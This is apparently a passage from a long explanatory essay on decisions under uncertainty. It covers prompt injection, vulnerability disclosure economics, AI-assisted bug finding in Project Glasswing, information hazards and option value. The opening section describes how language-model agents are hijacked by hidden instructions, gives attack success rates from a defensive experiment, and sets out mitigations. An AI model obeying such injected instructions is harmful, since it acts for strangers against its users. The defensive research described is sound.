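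Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have no such separation. They predict the next piece of text from everything they have received, whether from their owner or a stranger. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, though he does not claim to have proved it. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security non-profit, called it an "unresolved problem". The software company Red Hat, in *Beyond guardrails*, calls filters that try to catch hidden instructions "at best a safety net". A small filter may miss instructions that the main model can follow, and a filter as capable as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive.

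Developers have still made attacks much less likely to succeed. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and two other universities trained small AI agents to check, before each action, whether it served the user's request. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their attempts about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks that the researchers had picked for being especially vulnerable. One of the trained agents also completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%, so the protection did not come from refusing to work.

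Even a 0.5% success rate for attacks can be too high for some uses. If a hospital's AI system reads 1,000 hostile messages a year and each has a 0.5% chance of success, about five will succeed. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system can do. Five misleading summaries might be tolerable if staff check them against the original letters, but five altered prescriptions could kill someone.

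The same experiment suggests that the number of different weaknesses a search finds matters more than the number of successful attacks. The researchers used two automated tools to find attacks and trained a copy of the same agent on each tool's results. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but the agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack, failing at worst on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other. The sample is small, though the researchers saw the same pattern in three of their four tests. They suspect that both tools found a few attacks and then reworded them thousands of times, much like inspectors repeatedly testing a scanner with the same knife.

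Since nobody can remove the weakness, David C advises organisations to limit the harm it can do. He recommends using ordinary software to restrict the model's actions, whatever the model produces, and keeping records that would reveal an attacker's early attempts. He also advises distrusting any product whose seller claims to stop prompt injection altogether. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

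He also recommends a simple rule from an online discussion, under which a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. A stranger who emails a hospital cannot change patients' records, so an AI system reading the stranger's email should not be able to change them either. The rule would work even against attacks that nobody has yet discovered, but its author admits, according to the security news outlet The Record, that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Organisations that adopted AI agents to save labour may be unwilling to give up so much of the benefit.

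The history of the database attack is a reason to doubt that organisations will act in time. Security specialists described that attack in the 1990s, but David C writes that it peaked around 2010, because few of the websites that had come to depend on databases had protected themselves. A fix existed, but habits improved only after a decade of break-ins. Organisations will probably find it harder to act on the warning about prompt injection, because they have to accept less capable products instead of installing a repair.

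## When finding weaknesses also helps attackers

In the product example, only the organisation learned the result of its search for a hidden flaw. In practice, others often learn it too. When a software maker fixes a flaw, it has to ask its users to install the fix. Attackers can read that announcement, or compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, and then break into the computers of people who have not updated. Some of these attacks would not have happened if nobody had looked for the flaw.

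### Rescorla's argument

The security engineer Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), asked whether finding flaws prevents more harm than it causes. He compared two ways in which a flaw can come to light:

- *A defender finds it first.* The defender tells the maker, who publishes a description and a fix together. Attacks begin only then, against people who have not installed the fix, and die down over time.
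- *An attacker finds it first.* The attacker and a few associates exploit it in secret until someone notices. The maker then publishes a fix, and the same public attacks follow.

If secret attacks cost S and public attacks cost P, the first history costs P and the second costs S + P. It is therefore better for a defender to find a flaw than for an attacker to find it. But it may be better still if nobody finds it. A defender who has just discovered a flaw faces this choice:

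| Option | Nobody else finds the flaw | An attacker finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Report it | P | P |
| Keep quiet | 0 | S + P |

Reporting a flaw reduces the expected damage only if p × (S + P) > P, where p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find it, S is the damage from attacks while the flaw is secret, and P is the damage from attacks once it is public. In an invented example where S is 25 and P is 100, p must be above 80%. If automatic updates cut P to 4, the threshold falls to 4/29, or about 14%. Rescorla therefore recommended getting fixes installed faster.

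The value of p depends on how many flaws there are. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, each equally likely to be found, and people will find 50 of them during its lifetime. The chance that an attacker finds any particular flaw is then at most 5%, and removing 50 leaves attackers 950 others. If the program has only 60 flaws, the chance could be as high as 83%, and removing 50 leaves only 10. A search therefore reduces attacks only if attackers would have found the same flaws, or if it removes enough flaws to make the next one harder to find. When people find flaws in random order, these two conditions tend to hold or fail together.

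To see whether the stock was shrinking, Rescorla took 1,391 flaws from a US government index and dated each by the release of the earliest version it affected. If the stock were shrinking, people should find fewer flaws in a program as it ages. He found no statistically significant decline in discoveries for any of the four programs he examined, including Windows NT 4.0, which had 111 flaws. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, discoveries clearly declined only for the 1999 group.

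Rescorla then analysed all the flaws together, accepting that this would exaggerate how quickly they run out. The resulting curve implies that half are found in about 2.8 years, although his text gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another. Even if attackers would eventually find all the flaws, not reporting them postpones the harm. If people discount harm by 3% for each year of delay, reporting is worthwhile only if a flaw does at least 12% more harm when an attacker finds it first than when a defender does. At a 12% discount, the threshold is 52%. Rescorla doubted that the difference was even 10%, because secret attacks would soon be noticed and many computers stay unrepaired long after a fix appears.

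He claimed only that the data did not show a benefit large enough to justify the effort of searching, not that he had shown searching to be harmful. He also limited his argument to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw. Research on new kinds of flaw, on automatic ways of finding them and on defences might still be worthwhile.

### Attackers who search anyway

In his essay on the ethics of vulnerability research, Schneier supports searching for flaws because attackers are constantly looking for new ones and because people learn to build secure systems by breaking other people's. When a stranger shows him a design, he first asks what systems the designer has broken, because anyone can design a system that they cannot break themselves.

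His first reason does not answer Rescorla, who already assumed that any second discoverer would be an attacker. Attackers can search constantly without finding the particular flaw that a defender found. The second reason is stronger because Rescorla's calculation leaves out training. The value of training is hard to estimate, but a country whose engineers never practised finding flaws would probably build worse software. However, trainees need not publish every flaw they find, and they could learn part of the skill from flaws that software makers have already fixed.

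### Does the stock of flaws shrink?

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), tested Rescorla's finding on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They used the source code's history to trace 140 flaws reported over 7.5 years, and found that 87 were already in the code when that period began. People reported 58 of these in the first half of the period and 28 in the second, with one left out by the division. The 95% intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap, so the decline is unlikely to be due to chance.

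Even so, the stock of undiscovered older flaws shrank slowly. It took at least 2.6 years to find half of them, and the one statistical model that fitted the data well implied that about 68% had been found after 7.5 years. Meanwhile, new versions introduced the other 53 flaws.

Ozment and Schechter criticised Rescorla's data because the index he used often failed to list older versions that a flaw affected. But that error makes flaws look younger than they are, which by Rescorla's reasoning should have exaggerated depletion, so it does not easily explain why he found so little. The choice of OpenBSD may better explain why Ozment and Schechter found a decline. They chose it partly because, if even OpenBSD showed no decline, less careful projects would be unlikely to show one. The decline they found does not show that careless projects improve too. Neither study could measure how hard people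 were looking for flaws, and a fall in reports may mean only that people had lost interest.

Later work supports the OpenBSD result. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years and 263 flaws, and added 1,630 flaws in the Firefox browser. Both products became more secure, though newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. In a 2017 column for the computing association USENIX, Dan Geer and Jon Callas point out that nobody is adding new flaws to abandoned software, so every repair reduces the total. They suggest that this makes old programs worth fixing if many people still use them.

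### How often someone else finds the same flaw

*Rediscovery* is the independent finding of a vulnerability that someone else already knows. It is hard to study because people who hold secret flaws seldom reveal them. However, one group that develops exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws, gave RAND access to slightly more than 200 it had built over 14 years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the underlying flaws per year. On average, 6.9 years passed between the group's discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. According to The Intercept (2017), about a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months, another quarter lasted a decade or more, and severe flaws became public no sooner than minor ones.

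If others have a 5.7% chance of finding a given flaw each year, they have about a 16% chance of finding it within three years (1 − 0.943³). If an organisation keeps ten such flaws secret for that long, and the discoveries are independent, the chance that someone else finds at least one is about 83%.

These calculations assume a constant risk of rediscovery, which is only roughly true. A steady 5.7% a year would give 1.4% in the first 90 days, but Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* reports that RAND found less than 1%. Under Rescorla's inequality, a 16% chance of rediscovery justifies reporting a flaw only if secret attacks would do more than about five times as much damage as public ones. Rescorla assumed that secret attacks soon come to light, but RAND's figures suggest that attackers can use a flaw unnoticed for years. If so, secret attacks could do much more damage than he thought.

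Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more rediscovery than RAND did. They used developers' records to count how often a second person had reported the same flaw. The first version of their paper covered more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption software OpenSSL, and Naked Security reported its estimate as 15 to 20% within a year. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, then acknowledged two mistakes, and the revised rate was 12.7% overall. Chrome had the lowest rate, 10.8% for 2009 to 2017, and Android the highest, 21.9% for 2016 and 2017. In both products, over 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure, so at least 6% of Chrome's flaws and 13% of Android's were reported again in that time, compared with RAND's figure of under 1% in 90 days.

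The two studies' rates probably differ mainly because they examined different flaws. RAND's group kept flaws worth turning into weapons, which other people may rarely find. The flaws in *Taking Stock* were in popular products that many people search at the same time, often for rewards. That study's rate may also be too low, since people stop reporting a flaw once the maker has fixed it. Neither study measured how often an attacker secretly finds a flaw that a defender already knows, which is the figure Rescorla's argument depends on.

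### If flaws are unlimited

Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the number of undiscovered flaws is in practice unlimited. He starts from Alan Turing's proof that no general method can determine in advance whether any given program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs do, including whether they ever do something insecure. What counts as insecure also varies between organisations and changes over time. Spring concludes that defenders should concentrate on distributing fixes quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks, while continuing to write software carefully.

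Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it does not prove that any particular program has endless flaws. Engineers have proved that some small programs meet their specifications. Even if a program did have endless flaws, searching for them would still be useful, because some are much easier to find than others. Spring himself quotes Schneier, who thinks that flaws are plentiful but unevenly spread, and that removing the easy ones greatly improves security. An attacker who used to need a week to find a flaw may then need a year.

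Two people are most likely to independently discover the flaws that are easiest to find. A program can therefore have a high rate of rediscovery and still contain an enormous number of flaws. Rescorla's assumption that flaws are found in random order rules this out, though he suspected that people rediscover a few obvious flaws while the number of others hardly falls.

### What automated discovery changes

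All these rates come from people searching by hand or with older tools. AI models that find flaws cheaply should raise the rate of rediscovery, because an attacker and a defender who run similar models on the same code will often find the same flaws. The first row below uses RAND's rate, and the other two use illustrative rates.

| Chance of rediscovery per year | Within 90 days | Within three years |
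|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 1.4% | 16% |
| 20% | 5% | 49% |
| 50% | 16% | 88% |

Some early evidence suggests that different companies' AI tools find the same flaws. A Hacker News commenter quotes OpenAI as writing that its tool had independently identified four of six flaws that the makers of dnsmasq, a widely used networking program, later fixed. At least two of those four are also on Anthropic's public list of flaws that its models had found. One program is too few to estimate a rate of overlap, and OpenAI had a reason to choose a flattering example.

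By Rescorla's reasoning, finding and fixing flaws is more worthwhile when others are more likely to rediscover them. But automation also helps attackers work out from a published fix how to exploit the flaw it repairs, which increases the harm from public attacks. The supply of flaws could also run out faster if defenders scan code before attackers do, but not if programmers use AI to write new code faster than anyone can check it. Which effect is largest will depend a great deal on how quickly software makers can write fixes and users install them.

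### Project Glasswing

The largest public test so far is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and whose maintainers are often volunteers. According to its progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic follows the software industry's usual timetable. It reports weaknesses to the maintainers privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes first.

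Keeping a flaw secret for a short time carries little risk when others are as slow to rediscover it as RAND found, and a disclosure deadline gives maintainers a reason to act. Secrecy is riskier if attackers are likely to find the same flaw within weeks.

Coopersmith (2026) recorded the project's public figures for 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list. He noted that Anthropic used "disclosed" to mean reported to the maintainers, not made public. Anthropic (2026) gives the later figures.

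| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a fix | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, but the number without one rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, maintainers fixed about three flaws a day while Anthropic reported about 21. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. Some of the backlog may be false alarms, since 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check.

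Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the small number of fixes. Most reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers were also receiving a large number of worthless AI-generated reports from other people. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average.

The first reason is now much weaker. Even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only about two fifths of that batch after more than five months. The capacity explanation is better supported, because companies that search their own code fix flaws much faster. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool had fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

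Outsiders have found it hard to check the record. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's headline figures with its ledger, a public list with an entry for each flaw. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. After an August update, the headline figure was 421 fixes, but the ledger showed only 202. In June, VulnCheck had noticed that the ledger listed just 27. Garrity also found that, of the flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

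He doubted Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the flaws it had sent for checking were real, partly because the ledger contained more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. That comparison is weak evidence of false alarms, because Anthropic withdraws an entry if the flaw was already known, or if someone edits the details and the entry needs a new code (*About this dashboard*, 2026). By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 94.2% of them, which partly provides the false-alarm rate that critics of Mythos had asked for in April. But the firms work for Anthropic, and their count of real flaws includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. In November Anthropic also lowered some of its totals after finding that it had reported many flaws more than once.

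Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but thought there was "something fishy about the data", because maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws. He objected that Anthropic expected readers to trust it without details. The later figures make a shortage of labour the more likely explanation for the missing fixes, though not for the gap between the headline figure and the ledger. Anthropic has partly met his objection about trust by publishing a short code, called a *hash*, computed from the details of each flaw. Nobody can recover the details from the hash, but once Anthropic releases them, anyone can recompute it and confirm that the details have not changed.

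Counts of found and fixed flaws cannot show whether the project has prevented attacks. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding some of the same ones. But Anthropic, its contractors and the maintainers now hold lists of thousands of unfixed flaws, and stealing one of these lists would save an attacker a great deal of work. Anthropic expects other companies to have similar models soon. If it is right, attackers would probably have found many of these flaws anyway, and an early warning is worth having. But when seven flaws are found for every one fixed, money will probably do more good if it goes to helping maintainers than to finding more flaws.

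### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of danger an *information hazard*, which he defines as any risk of harm that arises from finding or spreading true information. He distinguishes hazardous data, such as the design of a weapon, from hazardous ideas, which can include even the fact that a certain kind of weapon is possible. Drawing attention to known information can also be hazardous. If experts publicly discuss which of a hundred known weaknesses worries them most, attackers learn where to start, even if they have already read about all of them.

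A flaw is harder to keep secret than it looks, because a maker that withholds the details but urges everyone to update a particular program has shown attackers which program to examine. Secrecy also leaves users unable to protect themselves from weaknesses they don't know about, and it prevents outsiders from checking claims made by whoever is keeping the secret.

When several people hold the same information, any one of them can release it, a problem Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten researchers learn something that would do more harm than good if published, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Researchers who can consult one another should therefore give weight to their colleagues' reluctance.

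### Viruses that might cause a pandemic

Biologists disagree about whether to search animals for unknown viruses and test which ones could spread among people. Supporters hope this work would let health services monitor the places where a dangerous virus is likely to emerge and give researchers an early start on vaccines and drugs. Earlier research on coronaviruses helped scientists design COVID-19 vaccines quickly.

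Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opposes the part of this work that would identify viruses capable of causing a pandemic. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he argues that publishing such a finding could give thousands of people the means to start one deliberately. His case is stronger than the corresponding case against searching software, for several reasons:

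- A software maker can send a fix to a billion devices in days. A vaccine takes months or years to develop and distribute, and researchers can't fully test whether it protects people from a virus that nobody has caught.
- The stock is huge. Carroll and colleagues (2018), in *The Global Virome Project*, estimated that mammals and birds carry about 1.7 million undiscovered viruses from the families of most concern, and identifying one does not remove it from nature.
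- Few attackers could do the research themselves, so rediscovery by an attacker is unlikely unless scientists do the work first.

Pandemics can also start naturally, without any published research. The dispute is therefore largely about whether knowing about a particular virus in advance would prevent more deaths from natural outbreaks than it would cause through misuse. Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen (2018), in *Pandemics: spend on surveillance, not prediction*, doubted that surveys of animal viruses could predict the next outbreak, and recommended watching for new infections in people instead. The coronavirus example does not settle this, because much of that research came after outbreaks had already happened. Monitoring hospitals, improving ventilation and developing vaccines against whole families of viruses all reduce the danger without anyone having to identify the worst virus first.

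### When to search and whom to tell

A small extension of Rescorla's inequality covers all these cases. Let p be the chance that attackers find a weakness without help, and H the harm they would then do if defenders knew nothing. Let r be the share of that harm that defenders can avoid if they know about the weakness, and k the chance that a search leaks it to attackers who would not have found it. Without a search, the expected harm is pH. With one, it is (p + (1 − p)k)(1 − r)H. Leaving aside the cost of the search itself, searching reduces the expected harm if

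p × r > (1 − p) × k × (1 − r)

The left side is the harm defenders avoid by being ready for attackers who would have come anyway. The right side is the harm from attackers who needed the leak. Publishing makes k equal to 1, but it may also raise r, because more people can protect themselves.

The table applies this to three invented cases, with H at 100 and a 5% chance that a confidential search leaks.

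| Weakness | p | r in confidence | r if published at once | Harm without a search | Harm with a confidential search | Harm if published at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a browser that updates itself | 50% | 90% | 60% | 50 | 5 | 40 |
| In a device whose maker has closed | 50% | 10% | 70% | 50 | 47 | 30 |
| Hard to find and hard to defend against | 1% | 20% | 30% | 1 | 5 | 70 |

For the browser, a confidential search is best, because the maker can fix the flaw before attackers hear of it. For the abandoned device, only the owners can do anything, by disconnecting or replacing it, so they have to know. In the third case it is best not to look. These results suggest the following conditions:

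- *Search* if attackers may well find the weakness themselves or already know it, and someone could use the warning to reduce the harm.
- *Search in confidence* if a small group can fix the weakness or contain it. Set a deadline, since the risk of rediscovery grows with time and the group may otherwise put off the work.
- *Publish* once most users have a fix, or earlier if attackers are already exploiting the weakness or users have to protect themselves.
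- *Refrain* if attackers are unlikely to find the weakness unaided, knowing about it would help defenders little, and a leak could do severe harm.

People will disagree about the values of p, r and k, as they do about the probability of a hidden flaw, but the answer for the browser does not depend much on them. With r at 90% and k at 5%, a confidential search reduces the harm whenever p is above about 0.6%. The third case depends much more on p, and the search would become worthwhile if p were above about 17%. Someone who thinks rival states are already doing the same research could therefore reasonably reject advice to refrain from it, although fear of a rival's secret research is easy to exaggerate.

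Researchers who want to avoid producing a dangerous finding have to decide early not to look for it. A software company that finds a flaw can still choose whether to report it privately or publicly, but once a laboratory has shown that a virus is dangerous, its staff know the result. Researchers therefore need to ask, before they begin, who else would learn of each possible finding.

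## Acting in steps while the evidence comes in

An organisation can usually start using a product on a small scale, learn from that use and then decide again. A small start is therefore worth more than its own payoffs, because the organisation can still choose any of its other options afterwards.

### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed the advantage of waiting when deciding whether to build on wild land. People who build now cannot easily restore the land later, even if they learn that it was worth more undeveloped. If they leave it alone, they can still build once they know more. Comparing only the average benefits of the two choices ignores this difference and makes building look better than it is. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

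The product table shows the same effect. Suppose again that the product has a 0.6 chance of working as claimed, a 0.2 chance of working poorly and a 0.2 chance of having a serious hidden flaw. Suppose also that the payoffs are split equally between two periods, and that the organisation learns during the first which of these is true. It can then stop using a product that works poorly and avoid half the loss. But if it has widely adopted a flawed product, it suffers the full loss of 200 even if it stops, because it cannot recall records that outsiders have already copied or altered.

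| Plan | Works as claimed | Works poorly | Hides a serious flaw | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot first, then adopt widely or stop | 80 | −5 | −20 | 43 |
| Pilot throughout | 60 | −10 | −40 | 26 |
| Adopt widely at once, stop if it works poorly | 100 | −10 | −200 | 18 |

By starting with a pilot, the organisation gives up 20 if the product works, because it gets only the pilot's benefit in the first period. In return, it can never lose more than 20.

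If we ignore the chance to learn, piloting throughout is worth 26 and adopting widely throughout is worth 16, so the pilot is better by 10. Once learning is included, the pilot is better by 25. The difference of 15 is the *option value*, which economists also call quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe it as a correction for people who have replaced uncertain outcomes with their averages. Working through the decision in stages, as in the table, already includes this value, so adding it again would count it twice.

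*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) showed that in an all-or-nothing choice, option value cannot exceed the value of information in the whole decision. Here that value is 17 (43 minus 26). It is larger than 15 because information also helps an early adopter a little, by letting it stop using a poor product. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that writers on investment often use "option value" to mean the whole net advantage of keeping a choice open when learning is possible, which would be 25 in this example.

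If the chance of a working product stays at 0.6 and the chance of a flaw is *q*, piloting first is worth 46 − 15*q* and adopting at once is worth 56 − 190*q*, so piloting first is better when *q* is above about 6%. Without learning, the threshold was 13%, so a colleague who puts the chance of a flaw at 10% should now choose the pilot instead of wide adoption.

The threshold is lower because the organisation can learn and because its first choice affects what it could gain or lose in the second period. If stopping early also halved the loss from a flaw, the first choice would no longer have that effect, and the threshold would return to 13%. The OECD's guidance on quasi-option value likewise lists three ingredients, namely uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn.

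An irreversible step can still be right, as Arrow and Fisher said. If the chance of a flaw is only 3%, adopting the product at once is worth about 50, compared with 46 for piloting it first.

### What a pilot has to reveal

In Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives with time, whether or not development goes ahead. The economist Myrick Freeman objected that people sometimes learn only by going ahead. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this strengthens the case for some development. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil under the seabed to sell. But biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without cutting the forest down, and Fisher and Hanemann thought environmental decisions were more often like this.

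A hospital choosing software may be in either position. If other hospitals adopt the program and publish their results, it can refuse at first and use those results to decide in the second period, which is worth 30 in the example. If it can learn only from its own use, it learns nothing by refusing at first, and its best option in the second period is an uninformed pilot, worth 13. Piloting first is better in both cases. A hospital that waits for others' results may also never get them, because the other hospitals may be waiting too.

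Freeman assumed that any amount of development would reveal everything, but a pilot may reveal much less. Suppose it shows whether the product works poorly but can't distinguish a product with a hidden flaw from a good one. After a successful pilot, the chance of a flaw is 25%, which is too high for wide adoption, so the organisation can only continue the pilot. The plan is now worth 27 instead of 43, barely more than piloting throughout and learning nothing.

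A six-month pilot on two wards may show whether nurses get useful warnings but fail to reveal security flaws, because criminals may not bother to attack such a small system. An organisation worried about such flaws should therefore combine its pilot with a deliberate search for them.

### Robust decision making, step by step

The product example has three states and a handful of plans, so a person can work out every combination by hand. RAND's method of robust decision making uses a computer to do this for much larger problems:

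1. People list their goals, their options and the factors they are unsure about, and build a model that connects them.
2. The computer runs every option through many futures, each with a different combination of values for the uncertain factors.
3. Analysts look for the conditions in which each option fails. A search program helps them to describe these briefly, for example "the plan fails if demand doubles and the price of fuel stays high".
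4. People revise the options to deal with those failures, and run them again.
5. They choose what to monitor and set triggers.

This way, people learn which conditions make a plan fail before they discuss how likely those conditions are. Even if a model has 30 uncertain factors, a plan's success may depend mainly on two or three, so people need to agree on fewer of them.

A *trigger* is an observation, chosen in advance, that leads to a specified change of plan. A hospital might decide to return its sepsis program to silent running if it catches no more than 8 of the first 20 patients with sepsis. If the program catches 60% of cases on average, this trigger has about a 6% chance of being set off by bad luck. If the program catches only 30%, the chance of setting off the trigger is about 89%. A higher threshold would detect more bad programs but also interrupt more good ones. Setting the trigger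 beforehand makes it harder for the program's supporters to explain away a poor result by saying that the first 20 patients were unusual.

### The Colorado River

Nearly 40 million people depend on water from the Colorado River. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs its main dams, used robust decision making in a 2012 study with the seven states that share the river. The analysts combined past flows, reconstructions of the distant past and climate projections with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate. This gave 23,508 futures, which a model simulated month by month until 2060. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

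The existing rules were likely to miss that goal if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long run and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Such conditions had occurred in the historical record.

The analysts then tested four packages of measures, including desalination, reuse of wastewater and conservation. Each year, a simulated manager checked the levels of the two largest reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years, and started the next project on the list whenever they fell below set thresholds. In futures with declining supply, the two packages that protected Lake Mead best cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package with a more environmental focus protected the lake less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion.

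In *Changing Midstream* (2015), Evan Bloom of RAND's graduate school tested different triggers for action. Acting at the first signs of trouble meant the plan missed its goals in fewer futures, but it widened the range of possible costs. Plans with triggers avoided the worst regrets of two fixed plans: keeping the current rules, which did badly in dry futures, and building everything, which wasted money in wet ones.

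Bloom also simulated how a planner's beliefs might change as the evidence came in. The planner began with a 50% probability that supply would decline, 25% that it would decline severely and 25% that it would not decline. In one simulated future with a severe decline, the planner had ruled out no decline by 2040 but was still unsure whether the decline was severe. Waiting for near-certainty would have left it too late to help much, since large water projects take years to build. In Bloom's illustrative plan, the planner therefore adds 2.1 million acre-feet of supply or savings a year by 2030 and then reviews the evidence. If the decline looks severe, the planner raises the total to more than 3.6 million in the next decade.

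The reservoirs continued to fall. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) concludes that the actions of the past two decades were not robust enough. This conclusion covers the 2007 operating rules and later drought agreements, not the packages in the 2012 study. Robust decision making can show people where their plans will fail, but it does not settle who should use less water, and after four years of talks the seven states had still not agreed on new long-term rules. The bureau therefore proposed a ten-year framework for 2027 to 2036 that could respond to changing flows and include a later agreement. It warned that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs.

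### Who chooses the futures

A water plan will fail in a larger share of the futures analysts test if they include more droughts, even though neither the plan nor the river has changed. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, measured this effect on a standard hypothetical problem in which a town must decide how much pollution to release into a lake. Changing the set of futures greatly changed how robust each option appeared, but had little effect on how the options ranked.

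This is reassuring, but it comes from one simplified lake, and other cases are less encouraging. McPhail and colleagues cite an airport study in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one when the analysts considered a narrow range of future demand, but lost when they considered a wide range. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* found that the best designs for managing water in a Tanzanian river basin differed in important ways depending on which group of climate scenarios the analysts used.

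For the Colorado, *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* compared four sets of futures. One set centred on recent history, one came from climate projections, one came from reconstructions of ancient flows, and one covered the whole range of the other three. The most important factors and the most secure water users differed between sets. The difference in factors could lead planners to monitor the wrong thing and so choose poor triggers.

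The dispute continues outside academic journals. After the bureau published its draft options in January 2026, Aspen Journalism reported that river experts and water managers had objected that the bureau's estimates of future flow did not account for scarcity caused by climate change.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) partly addresses this problem by distinguishing how well an option performs across a broad range of flows from the particular flows in which it is likely to fail. The analysts' choice of futures heavily affects the measure of overall performance but has much less effect on which flows are likely to cause failure. For example, the bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach (Methods)* (2026) finds that one option would probably let the Lake Powell reservoir fall below 3,500 feet if the river's flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year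 over a ten-year drought. The average was 11.8 million from 2012 to 2021, the worst ten years on record. Readers can see that this option would probably fail if those flows recurred, even if they disagree about how likely that is. They still have to trust the model, and the analysts can only find failures in the kinds of future they thought to include.

Emergency planners face the same difficulty. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that American officials once used 15 national scenarios to decide what emergency services needed. Twelve were about terrorism, so the list of needs leaned towards terrorism too. For AI crises, Mengesha and colleagues propose describing each scenario by three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and including every combination. Analysts still influence the result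 by choosing the features, but others can see what they chose.

In a pilot, the research team rated 13 of 65 things a government might need to do in such crises. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules, which suggests a government could start on them before deciding how cautious to be. But the team gave the ratings itself, at most two per item, and says it considers the ranking tentative.

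### When waiting for proof is the risk

Option value is a reason to prefer choices that keep other choices open, and sometimes that means acting early. If an enemy is recording encrypted messages to read with a future quantum computer, the sender cannot take those messages back. Delaying the switch to quantum-resistant encryption therefore exposes more messages irreversibly.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, expressed the deadline as a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which secrets must last, *y* the number of years it will take to replace the old encryption, and *z* the number of years until someone has the machine. Some secrets will be exposed if

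*x* + *y* > *z*

The last message under the old encryption is sent in year *y* and must stay secret until year *x* + *y*. If the machine arrives before then, anyone who recorded the message can read it too soon. The table uses invented figures and assumes that the replacement takes 7 years and the machine arrives in year 12.

| Secrets must last | *x* + *y* | Messages exposed, if someone recorded them |
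|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | None |
| 10 years | 17 | Those sent from year 2 to year 7 |
| 25 years | 32 | Those sent in the past 13 years and the next 7 |

If an organisation in the second row began the replacement only when someone demonstrated the machine in year 12, it would finish in year 19, and 17 years of messages would be exposed instead of 5. If a government built the machine secretly, proof would come even later.

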